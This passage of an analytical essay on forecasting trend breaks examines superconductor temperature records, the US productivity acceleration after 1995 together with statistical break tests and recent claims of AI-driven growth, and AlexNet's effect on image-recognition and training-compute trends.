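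The record did not rise again until March 2026. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, report 151 K in the same mercury-based compound that set the record in 1993. Chu, whose yttrium compound started the rush in 1987, co-led the study. Researchers already knew that high pressure raises this compound's critical temperature. The team squeezed tiny crystals between diamonds at 10 to 30 gigapascals (GPa), or 100,000 to 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled them to 4.2 K and then quickly released the pressure, after which the crystals kept most of the increase in critical temperature.

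The improvement is fragile. One sample held its state for at least three days at 77 K, but another's critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature. The samples measured only 50 to 80 micrometres, according to Dumé (2026) in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*. Deng and colleagues expect to reach higher temperatures by refining the method. The room for improvement in this compound looks limited, because its critical temperature peaks at about 164 K under pressure, and the crystals in the main experiments ended up several degrees below the values they had reached while squeezed.

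A gain of 18 K in 33 years is 0.55 K a year, much closer to the rate before 1986 than to the 5.7 K a year just after it. The record was about 104 K above the 1911–1974 trend line in 1993 and is about 112 K above it in 2026. Over the whole century, the years from 1986 to 1993 therefore look like a level jump that took seven years. An observer who called it a trend break in 1993 would have described the previous six years correctly, but the faster rate did not continue over the next thirty.

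### Superconductors under extreme pressure

Other materials have much higher critical temperatures, but only under enormous pressure. The mercury compound reached 164 K at 31 GPa in 1994. Hydrides, which are compounds of hydrogen with another element, later exceeded that. A sulphur hydride reached 203 K at 150 GPa, and in 2019 researchers reported up to 260 K for a lanthanum hydride at 190 GPa, almost two million times atmospheric pressure.

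The later high-pressure records belong in a separate series, because the 1986–1993 records needed no applied pressure and a power cable can't be run inside the diamond presses used for the later ones. A combined chart would rise from 133 K in 1993 to 260 K in 2019, an average of 4.9 K a year, and the fast trend would seem to have continued almost unchanged. AI Impacts wisely ends its list of discontinuities in 1993, although its chart also includes a hydrogen-sulphur compound from 2015.

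The hydrides followed a similar pattern. They brought very large gains for a few years, but in 2026 Deng and colleagues still gave the 2019 result as the highest critical temperature to date.

### Why a new class of materials runs out

All the records from 1986 to 1993 came from copper oxides. A simple model shows how a new class like this can produce fast progress that then fades, even if researchers work at the same pace throughout. Suppose the class has 100 members, and laboratories test ten a year in random order. As in the earlier count of record advances, the *n*th compound tested is the best so far with probability 1/*n*. The expected number of records is then:

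| Year of the search | Compounds tested by the end | Expected new records that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

The same rule implies that researchers must double the total number of compounds they have tested to have an even chance of beating the current best. After a thousand compounds, that means testing another thousand.

In real searches, chemists don't pick compounds at random but modify the best one they have, so they find the good ones earlier and progress in the early years is even faster. Effort also rose sharply after 1986. OTA estimated that about 1,000 people in the United States, 1,200 in Japan and 2,000 in the Soviet Union were working full-time on these materials in 1989. Both effects exhaust the class of compounds sooner. The model makes a long plateau after a burst of records unsurprising, but it can't show that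 133 K is the limit for copper oxides at ordinary pressure.

A new class of materials can therefore raise the rate of progress until researchers have found its best members. Forecasting how long that will take requires knowing how many promising variants remain and whether any theory predicts which are best. In 1990 OTA reported that no theory explained why the copper oxides were superconductors at all. Another fast period would probably have required another new class of materials, as the one under high pressure did.

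### Jumps that did not happen

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K. At AI Impacts' earlier rate of 0.41 K a year, this would have equalled more than 600 years of progress, far more than any real discontinuity in the series. Within about four weeks, other laboratories had failed to reproduce the result and had traced the sudden drop in resistance to a copper sulphide impurity.

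High-pressure claims took longer to resolve than the claim about LK-99, which many laboratories could make from a simple recipe. Few laboratories can work at 267 GPa, the pressure at which Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity at 15 °C in *Nature* in October 2020. Critics questioned how the group had processed its data, and *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022. *Nature* published the group's second room-temperature paper, on a lutetium hydride, in March 2023 and retracted it that November.

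The first thing to check about a claimed jump is whether it happened. Errors can be any size, but real advances above a certain size are rare, so the most spectacular claims may include an unusually high share of errors. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of claims of room-temperature superconductivity are true, and that an independent laboratory confirms a true claim 90% of the time and mistakenly confirms a false one 5% of the time. One confirmation raises the chance that the claim is true from 2% to 27%, and a second raises it to 87%. If the first attempt fails, the chance drops to 0.2%. Replication can take weeks, whereas a change in the rate of progress takes years to confirm.

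The two jumps of 1986 and 1987 were reproducible. Deng and colleagues apply the same standard to their own work. One of their samples showed possible superconductivity at 172 K, but they could not reproduce it despite repeated attempts, so they claim only 151 K as the record.

### The forecasts of 1987 and what people built

The jump in critical temperature led to high expectations for everyday technology, starting with electricity. Time reported that high-voltage lines lost as much as 20% of the energy sent through them, and that superconducting cables would save billions of dollars. In theory, a handful of underground cables could supply a whole city. But in 1996 Lubkin's *Power Applications of High-Temperature Superconductors* still described the materials as promising for cables and magnets. In 2014 the German city of Essen began using a one-kilometre superconducting cable, then the longest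 in any power grid.

Time's *Trains That Can Levitate* called levitating trains a safe prediction. Yet a Japanese prototype had already reached 321 miles per hour in 1979 with the older, helium-cooled superconductors, so a lack of suitable magnets was not keeping such trains out of service. OTA concluded in 1990 that even room-temperature superconductors would do little for them in the United States, because land and guideways made up most of the cost. The high-speed line that began commercial service in Shanghai in 2004 uses ordinary electromagnets.

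A forecast about ships came closer to being right. The physicist Yoshiro Saji told Time he hoped to complete a 100-ton magnetically propelled ship within four years, thanks to the new materials. A Japanese ship of this kind, *Yamato 1*, sailed in Kobe harbour in 1992, but it used helium-cooled magnets of the old type and reached only about 15 kilometres per hour.

Reagan's speech mentioned predictions of a supercomputer on a single chip, but computers still run on semiconductors. Time's *Magazine Contents Page* (1987) expected medical scanners to become "dime-a-dozen". They still use superconducting wires in liquid helium, as Chemical Processing's *AI accelerates search for higher temperature superconductors* describes. OTA thought two more modest uses, magnetic sensors and simple microwave devices, were realistic by about 1995.

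Most of these forecasts treated critical temperature as a measure of usefulness. A cable or magnet also has to carry a large current, survive mechanical stress and cost less than the alternative. Kamper and Clark (1987), in *Superconductivity*, report that speakers at the conference where Reagan spoke had already named the main obstacles. In even a modest magnetic field, the new ceramics could carry only a tiny fraction of the current that large machines needed. They were also too weak to withstand the forces in a magnet, and thin films of them needed heat treatment at 900 degrees, which would destroy other layers of a chip. The speakers thought these problems could probably be solved, but that it would take years rather than months.

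Expectations about practical use fell more slowly than the pace of new records. In OTA's 1988–89 survey, American companies expected their first products in 1992 on average, and Japanese companies in 2000. In 1994, The Christian Science Monitor's *High-Temperature Superconductors Foster New Industry* cited estimates that the industry would be worth $8–12 billion by 2000. Chu (1995) wrote that superconducting trains and ultrafast computers were not realistic goals for the time being, but he still expected more efficient power equipment and better mobile communications fairly soon.

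According to OTA's report, most observers expected wide commercial use in 10 to 20 years, between 2000 and 2010. Even that was probably too early. Boebinger (2019), in *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise*, dates the promise to a physics meeting 32 years earlier, in 1987.

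## US productivity after 1995: a faster trend without a jump

US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s. No single advance caused a jump like those in superconductors, and economists argued for years about whether the trend had changed.

Labour productivity is what businesses produce per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. Its main series covers nonfarm businesses, about three-quarters of the economy, and begins in 1947.

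| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | about 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since 1947. These differences are large over a working life, since output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8% a year but takes 47 years at 1.5%.

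In the jump-and-slope equation for 1995, c is about zero and d is about 1.5 points a year. Productivity was only 1.5% above the old trend line after one year, too little to notice, but it was 14% above by 2004.

### The new economy

Many people in the late 1990s believed that computers and the internet had created a "new economy" that would keep growing faster. In a 1997 *Wired* magazine article, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden predicted 25 years of prosperity. The most influential optimist was Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Faster productivity growth allows the economy to grow faster without inflation. In 1996 Greenspan resisted colleagues who wanted higher interest rates, partly because he thought the official figures understated productivity. He was more careful about the long run, saying in a January 2000 speech that people looking back from 2010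 might see a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation, another speculative bubble, or elements of both.

Economists estimate how much computers contributed with growth accounting, which splits productivity growth into parts:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + improvement in workers' skills + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that changes in labour and capital don't explain, so it includes the effects of new technology, better management and errors in the data.

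Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, applied this method in 2000. They found that productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Businesses' growing stock of computers, software and communications equipment accounted for nearly half a point. Faster improvement in how manufacturers made computers and chips added about a quarter of a point. These two contributions from information technology made up about two-thirds of the acceleration.

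Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted that the new economy measured up to electricity or the car. In 2000 he compared 1995–99 with 1972–95 and found that productivity growth had risen by 1.35 percentage points. He attributed about 0.5 points to the business cycle, because in a boom companies get more out of their existing workers before they hire. He traced the rest to factories making computers and other durable goods, and found no acceleration in the trend in the other 88% of the private economy.

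Both analyses found that computer manufacturing had improved very fast. They differed on whether computers were making the businesses that bought them more productive. Growth accounting can't fully settle this, because it assumes that a computer adds to output in proportion to its cost. It also can't show how long an acceleration will last. Growth that comes from buying ever more computing power depends on computer prices continuing to fall quickly.

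Gordon's explanation for the boom soon looked doubtful, because productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and the weak job market that followed. But *Okun's Law and Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations* (Gordon, 2016) uses a different measure and suggests that the surge of 2001–04 may have been partly "a measurement illusion".

### Testing for a break at a known date

The standard test for whether a trend changed at a given date is named after the economist Gregory Chow. For quarterly productivity growth it works as follows:

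1. Calculate one average for the whole period and add up the squared differences between that average and each quarter's growth. Call the sum S.
2. Split the data at the chosen date and do the same for each part, using its own average. Call these sums S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)], where n is the number of quarters and k is the number of values fitted to each part, here 1.
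4. Compare F with the value it would exceed in only 5% of series without a break, which is about 3.9 in this case.

Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so S is never smaller than S₁ + S₂. F measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

Suppose, as an illustration, that growth averaged 1.5% over the 88 quarters of 1973–1995 and 3% over the 36 quarters of 1995–2004, and that quarterly growth, stated at an annual rate, varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. F is then about 6.4. If there were no break, a value this high would occur about 1% of the time, so the test shows a clear break in 1995.

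### Choosing the date after seeing the data

The 1% figure is valid only if economists chose 1995 without looking at the productivity data, but they chose it because growth picked up around then. Any series that varies at random has some date at which the averages before and after differ most. Picking that date amounts to running the test at every date and keeping the strongest result. If the search covers the middle 70% of a long series with no break, the highest F statistic exceeds the ordinary 5% critical value more than a third of the time.

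In 1993 Donald Andrews published critical values that allow for this search. An analyst calculates F at every date in the middle 70% of the series and compares the highest value with a limit of about 8.7 instead of 3.9. In the illustration, F is 6.4, which is above 3.9 but below 8.7, assuming no other date gives a higher value. Growth of 3% would have had to last about 58 quarters, or over fourteen years, for F to reach 8.7, but the fast period lasted about nine years.

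The Andrews test checks for a break only in the middle 70% of a series, because an average over a few quarters at either end is too unreliable. In a series that runs from 1947 to 2026, that range ends around 2014, so the test is unsuitable for more recent changes.

A series can also have several breaks, as US productivity appears to. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding them. It calculates the squared error for every possible segment of the series, then uses these results to find the best set of break dates for each number of breaks. This takes much less computation than trying every combination of dates, because fifty years of quarterly data contain about 20,000 possible segments but 1.3 million ways of placing three breaks. More breaks always improve the fit, so the method tests whether each additional one improves it by more than chance would. It also gives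 a confidence interval for each date.

The analyst must also set a minimum length for each segment, often 15% of the series. For data since 1947 that is twelve years, which would rule out a separate fast period from 1995 to 2004. A shorter minimum allows such a period but also makes it easier to mistake noise for a break.

### What economists found

Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied tests of this kind to productivity in durable goods manufacturing. Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity* describes the data as monthly growth rates from March 1947 to April 2001, based on industrial production and average weekly hours. Hansen found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. Even with about 650 observations, the date of the clearest break is uncertain by several years.

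Hansen's result does not settle the dispute with Gordon, who agreed that productivity in durable goods had accelerated. Gordon's doubts were about the rest of the economy, which Hansen's data do not cover.

*Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) models trend growth as switching between two regimes, high and low, at unknown times. The regime can't be observed directly, so the model calculates the probability of each from the data. Kahn and Rich found a switch to low growth in the early 1970s and "striking evidence" of a switch back in the mid-1990s. The published version (Kahn, 2007) puts the return to high growth in 1997.

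Productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a change, according to a conference version of *Tracking the new economy*, so Kahn and Rich added data on consumption and labour compensation. In standard growth theory, both grow at the same rate as productivity in the long run, and households that expect higher incomes start spending more before the income arrives. These series can therefore help separate a lasting change from a few good years.

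### How long a change stays hidden

A simple formula shows why productivity data alone gave so little evidence. The average of n quarters has a standard error of σ ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation of growth in individual quarters. If trend growth changes by δ, the change becomes as large as two standard errors when

n = (2σ ÷ δ)²

With σ at 3 points and δ at 1.5 points, n is (6 ÷ 1.5)² = 16 quarters, or four years. Halving the change quadruples the detection lag.

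| Change in trend growth | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 16 | 4 |
| 1.1 points | 30 | 7½ |
| 0.7 points | 73 | 18 |
| 0.5 points | 144 | 36 |

The formula understates how long detection takes. After 16 quarters, the observed change is equally likely to be above or below two standard errors, so an observer has only an even chance of detecting the acceleration. An 80% chance takes about 32 quarters. For the acceleration that began in 1995, that means waiting until about 2003, just before it ended. The formula also omits the uncertainty that arises because observers do not know the old growth rate exactly and usually search for the break date.

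Two standard errors may not be enough to make a new trend likely either. In this example, a typical run of 16 quarters after a real change multiplies the odds of a new trend by about 7. That would raise the 2% starting chance in the earlier invented example to 13%. Reaching 50% would take about 31 quarters.

Changes in trend can be detected sooner in less noisy data. If consumption followed the same trend with half the noise, a change of 1.5 points would be detectable after 4 quarters instead of 16. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report that their model can detect changes in trend within a year or two.

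### The slowdown that followed

When Kahn and Rich published that report in 2006, productivity growth had recently been weak, but their model indicated that the trend was still strong. In 2014 John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, dated the end of the fast period to about 2004, several years before the 2008 financial crisis that many people had blamed for the slowdown. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily, which suggests that the boost from computers had faded.

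The additional data may have skewed the model's results in 2006. Consumption reflects households' expectations about the future, which can be wrong, as economists' can. During the housing boom, people also borrowed against rising house prices and spent the money. High consumption in those years was therefore weaker evidence of fast productivity growth than the theory implies.

The optimists of the 1990s correctly saw that productivity growth had accelerated, but they wrongly expected the faster growth to last. A forecast of 3% annual growth from 2004 to 2019 would have overestimated productivity in 2019 by about a quarter. After 2004, productivity grew at almost exactly its 1973–1995 rate, but from a level about 14% higher than the earlier trend would have produced. As with superconductors, the apparent new trend was closer to a jump in level, spread over several years.

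### Is productivity growing faster again?

Claims of a new productivity boom became common in 2025 and 2026, and many credit AI. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said on 16 November 2026 that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average". Like Greenspan, Warsh believes higher productivity would let the economy grow without worsening inflation. Many of his colleagues are more worried that building data centres is raising prices now.

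In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Over the year to that quarter, it rose by 2.1%, down from 2.8% over the year to the end of 2025. Growth has averaged 2.2% since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

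An increase of 0.7 points is too small to confirm after 27 quarters; by the formula above, that would take 73. With quarterly noise of 3 points, the difference between the two periods is about one standard error, and the Andrews test in its usual form excludes breaks this recent. The data fit a modest acceleration about as well as no acceleration.

A growth rate of 2.2% is also almost exactly halfway between the slow periods' 1.5% and the 3% of 1995–2004. In a model that has only those two regimes, like Kahn and Rich's, but uses only productivity data, growth halfway between them favors neither, so nearly seven years of data would leave the odds almost unchanged.

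Some people compare shorter periods and find a larger acceleration. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. That 1.1-point increase would take about 30 quarters to detect, and only 15 had passed by the third quarter of 2026. CSIS considers the data too limited to show whether AI is responsible.

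The starting year matters a great deal here, because productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022. The official annual figures give these averages:

| Years included | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 2.4% |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4% |
| 2021–2025 | 1.6% |

Average productivity growth looks like a boom when measured from after the bad year, but including that year lowers it to the slow pace seen before 2019. Starting in late 2019 raises the average again because measured productivity rose sharply in 2020. Much of that rise came from the pandemic putting many people in low-paid service jobs out of work, which raised the average output per hour of the remaining workers.

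### Revised data

The BLS revises even its figures for past years. In March 2026, it raised its estimate of productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0% and of average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. It did so because employees had worked fewer hours than it previously estimated, not because businesses had produced more.

The 0.2-point revision increased the gap with the previous business cycle from 0.5 to 0.7 points. Under the detection formula, this reduced the time needed to confirm the gap from 144 quarters to 73. Later revisions can go in either direction, so that time could increase again. In November 2026, the BLS raised its second-quarter figure from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, only a few months after first publishing it.

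The economist Alex Imas had written that AI's benefits were not yet visible in national productivity figures. He changed his view after an upward revision to those figures and now sees signs of gains from AI (Imas 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But economists can't identify the cause from a revised total. They need to compare industries that use AI heavily with those that don't.

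### AI's part in the recent growth

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But adoption explained little of the national increase since late 2022, most of which came from a small set of industries. EIG, a think tank, found a positive but uncertain relationship between adoption in 2025 and the increase in each sector's contribution to growth. AI raises productivity in the baseline model of *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026).

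Faster growth in sectors that use AI may not be caused by AI. According to Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026), the economist Ernie Tedeschi found that sectors with high AI adoption were already growing faster before the pandemic, when few people used large language models. The better test is whether growth in these sectors has sped up compared with their own past growth and with other sectors.

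Tedeschi also found that total factor productivity had barely changed. He attributed the higher output per hour to businesses making more use of their existing buildings and equipment. This resembles Gordon's 2000 argument, since companies can use idle capacity only until it runs out.

Timing is another problem for the AI explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that generative AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent increase probably reflects older causes. They expect large and lasting effects later and note that AI is already speeding up some research, so their conclusion about the past is compatible with Warsh's forecast.

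Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic about the present. The newsletter geekway, in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, quotes him as saying that the economy is moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". It also reports his colleague Daniel Rock's suggestion that the gains now visible come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to affect national figures. If Rock is right, this would explain why the faster growth in some sectors began before the pandemic, but the recent figures would not be evidence that generative AI has changed the trend.

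Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Productivity grew 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, so Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. Brynjolfsson is therefore the favourite, but he could win even if AI has no effect, since 1.8% is below the average growth rate since 1947.

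## AlexNet, 2012: a modest jump that began a new trend

In September 2012 the neural network AlexNet won a yearly image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Measured in years of earlier progress, this was a small jump compared with the *Great Eastern* or the superconductors of 1987. But image recognition then improved much faster than before, and AlexNet's method spread through most of AI research within a few years.

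### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have sorted into categories. Its organisers held a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" or "water bottle", and then ran it on new photographs without labels. The program named five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among them.

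| Year | Winner | Wrong answers | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% | 47% |

The 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%.

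For the earlier winning programs, engineers chose which features to measure in each image, such as patterns of edges and colours, and a fairly simple classifier learned which features went with which category. AlexNet instead learned its own features from the raw pixels. It was a deep neural network, which passed each image through many layers of simple computing units, and training adjusted its 60 million internal numbers. Its creators, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

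### Three to six years of progress

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump with the method AI Impacts used for ships. The result depends on which quantity one expects to change at a steady rate.

| Quantity | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4 years |
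| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

In the first row, the 9.4-point improvement equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 2.9 years after subtracting the one year that had passed. AI Impacts finds the other two scales more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on all three scales.

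But the earlier trend consists of a single step between two contests. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the six years in the last row would have been ten. The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between those two contests, which could easily have shifted the winning score by a point. The percentile rank is even less informative, because there is only one earlier step to compare with AlexNet's.

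The 2012 runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, is a better comparison because it was scored on the same test as AlexNet and didn't use a deep network. If its 26.2% error rate shows what the older methods could do by then, they had improved by only two percentage points in two years. In that case, AlexNet was about 10, 13 or 17 years ahead, depending on the scale. Even 17 years would put it in the lowest third of AI Impacts' list of jumps, below the Fairey Delta 2.

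### The contests after 2012

If AlexNet had been only a one-time jump, the error rate would have kept falling by about 9% a year and reached 12.6% in 2015. Instead, it fell by an average of 40% a year, to 3.6%. The 2014 and 2015 winners each cut the previous winner's error rate by a larger proportion than AlexNet had.

The change could be detected quickly because the measure had little noise. The choice of test photographs could shift a winning score by less than half a point, and the 2013 winning score was more than three points below the level-jump forecast. That single result might still have been another unusually large advance. By the 2014 contest, a faster trend was the better explanation, so detection took about two years, much less time than for US productivity.

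Other teams adopted the method almost at once. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep-learning model in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep networks in 2013 and almost all teams did in 2014. Nine of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification contest beat AlexNet's score. An Oxford team's error rate fell from 27.0% with hand-designed features in 2012 to 7.3% with a deep network in 2014. The gain therefore didn't depend on one exceptional group, and rivals had a reason to copy the method, whereas shipbuilders had no reason to copy the *Great Eastern*.

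Deep networks also spread to other kinds of problem. A table of AI models compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, includes a speech recogniser from December 2012, a game-playing program from December 2013 and two neural translation systems from September 2014. DeepMind's first AlphaGo followed in 2015 and Google's large translation system in 2016.

The contest can't show how long the faster progress lasted, because it ended in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25% and little room for improvement remained. A longer record exists for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

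### Training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the compute used to train 123 important AI systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with the improvement in computer chips. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives a 50-fold increase and the later rate about a two-million-fold one.

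This was a trend break without a jump, like the one in US productivity. Sevilla and colleagues see no discontinuity at the break, and the two growth rates barely change if they place it in 2012 instead of 2010. They estimated the earlier rate from only 19 systems, though the difference between the two rates is far larger than the uncertainty in either. Compute also measures what developers put into a model, which may not translate into ability at a constant rate.

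Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly less than the 6.0 × 10¹⁷ for another image-recognition system published two months earlier, so AlexNet did not set a record for training compute. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of the deep-learning era because large networks, deep networks and training on GPUs all existed before AlexNet. The new trend had probably begun before AlexNet drew attention to it.

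People took much longer to notice the trend in compute. The earliest analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite is from 2018. It used 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, considerably faster than it did over the following years.

The faster growth has continued. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that training compute for notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet's.

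There may have been smaller changes since. In 2024 Epoch AI found strong evidence that compute growth among the ten largest models had slowed around 2018 to about fourfold a year, still far above the pre-2010 rate of about 1.5-fold. The fast period in compute has now lasted about 16 years, compared with seven for superconductors and nine for productivity.

### What an observer could know in late 2012

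An observer in late 2012 had none of these later figures. The jump's size was unremarkable and its percentile rank was almost uninformative, so neither gave a forecaster much reason to expect a new trend. The evidence about what had caused the jump was more useful.

The method was general because AlexNet learned the features it needed from the training data, and nothing in its design was specific to objects such as foxes or water bottles. The same team also won the 2012 contest for locating an object within a photograph, with an error rate of 34.2% against 50.0% for the runner-up.

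The data and computing power that AlexNet relied on could also grow. When the Toronto team added more ImageNet photographs to the training data, the error fell from 16.4% to 15.3%. GPUs were mass-produced and improving, and a laboratory with more money could buy more of them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that deep learning took over AI because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and better computers, not because of a major intellectual advance. If this is right, the supply of data and chips was a better guide to future progress than the contest score.

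Finally, deep networks had already worked elsewhere. Sevilla and colleagues describe networks that won a traffic-sign contest and set records in reading handwritten digits before AlexNet. In speech recognition, participants in a 2009 workshop had suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its difficulties. By 2012 four leading speech laboratories expected deep networks to bring major advances, so researchers had identified the cause of the jump before it happened.

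The 2012 entries that didn't use deep networks serve as a rough control group. The best of them had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Some of the categories had changed, so the older methods may have improved a little, but their results showed no sign that progress was accelerating across the field.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new regime had a 2% chance beforehand and that a jump of this size was twice as likely under a new regime as without one. The jump alone raises the chance to 4%. If the evidence about the cause was also ten times as likely under a new regime, the chance rises to 29%. That factor of ten is a guess that covers all the evidence about the cause together, because the separate pieces overlap. On these figures, a new regime was a serious possibility by the end of 2012 but still less likely than not.

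### Reasons for doubt

AlexNet was a single entry in a single contest. Large improvements were also common in machine learning, as Sevilla and colleagues note, citing earlier networks that beat all their competitors on other tasks. If several such jumps had already attracted little notice, one more was weak evidence of a new trend. However, many of those earlier jumps also came from deep networks, so they could equally be read as the first results of the new trend.

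The history of neural networks, which dated from the 1950s, was discouraging too. Researchers had been enthusiastic about them before and then lost interest. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, who wrote that most of the field had "largely forsaken" AlexNet's type of network until the 2012 contest. The best answer to the sceptic was that data and computing power had been too scarce earlier. This was plausible but also convenient, because it excused every past failure.

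Even an observer who accepted it could not have known how much the method would improve with more data and computing. In 2012, adding extra photographs improved the result by about one point. Nothing in that gain indicated that developers would increase compute a billionfold or that doing so would keep improving results.

### Methods that did not start a trend

The causes of AlexNet's success look obvious now partly because people study it in light of the progress that followed. A fair test of this kind of evidence would also include methods that looked promising at the time but produced no further progress.

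The contest AlexNet won in 2012 had seen a large single advance the year before. The Xerox team won in 2011 with Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's hand-designed features as a long list of numbers. Its error had fallen from 33.6% to 25.8% in a year, almost as many points as AlexNet took off the record. Fisher vectors worked on photographs of any kind, and rivals adopted them. The Tokyo and Oxford teams both used them in 2012 but finished at 26.2% and 27.0%, and Xerox's own error rose to 27.1%. By 2014 almost every team had switched to deep networks.

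Training on GPUs was not a reliable sign of a new trend either. The winner of the 2011 object-location contest had trained a different type of classifier on a GPU, and that approach did not become dominant in the field.

Symbolic AI is a much larger example. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers tried to build general intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. Koch and Peterson describe a period of many competing theories and huge government grants, which ended when projects fell short of their early promise and funders withdrew. Supporters of symbolic AI could claim at least as much generality as AlexNet's could. Handwritten rules were harder to scale up than collections of photographs, but this is much easier to see now than it was in 1980.

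Nobody seems to have counted the methods that had a general design, inputs that could grow and early successes in several fields but then faded, so the factor of ten in the calculation above can't be checked. An observer can still guard against hindsight by writing down what a proposed cause predicts. In late 2012, someone who thought deep networks were the cause could have predicted that several rival teams would beat 16.4% within a year by adopting them, and nine did. The same prediction about Fisher vectors a year earlier, with 25.8% as the score to beat, would have failed, because only the AlexNet team beat that score in 2012.

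## Reasoning models, 2024: finding a trend break in AI measures

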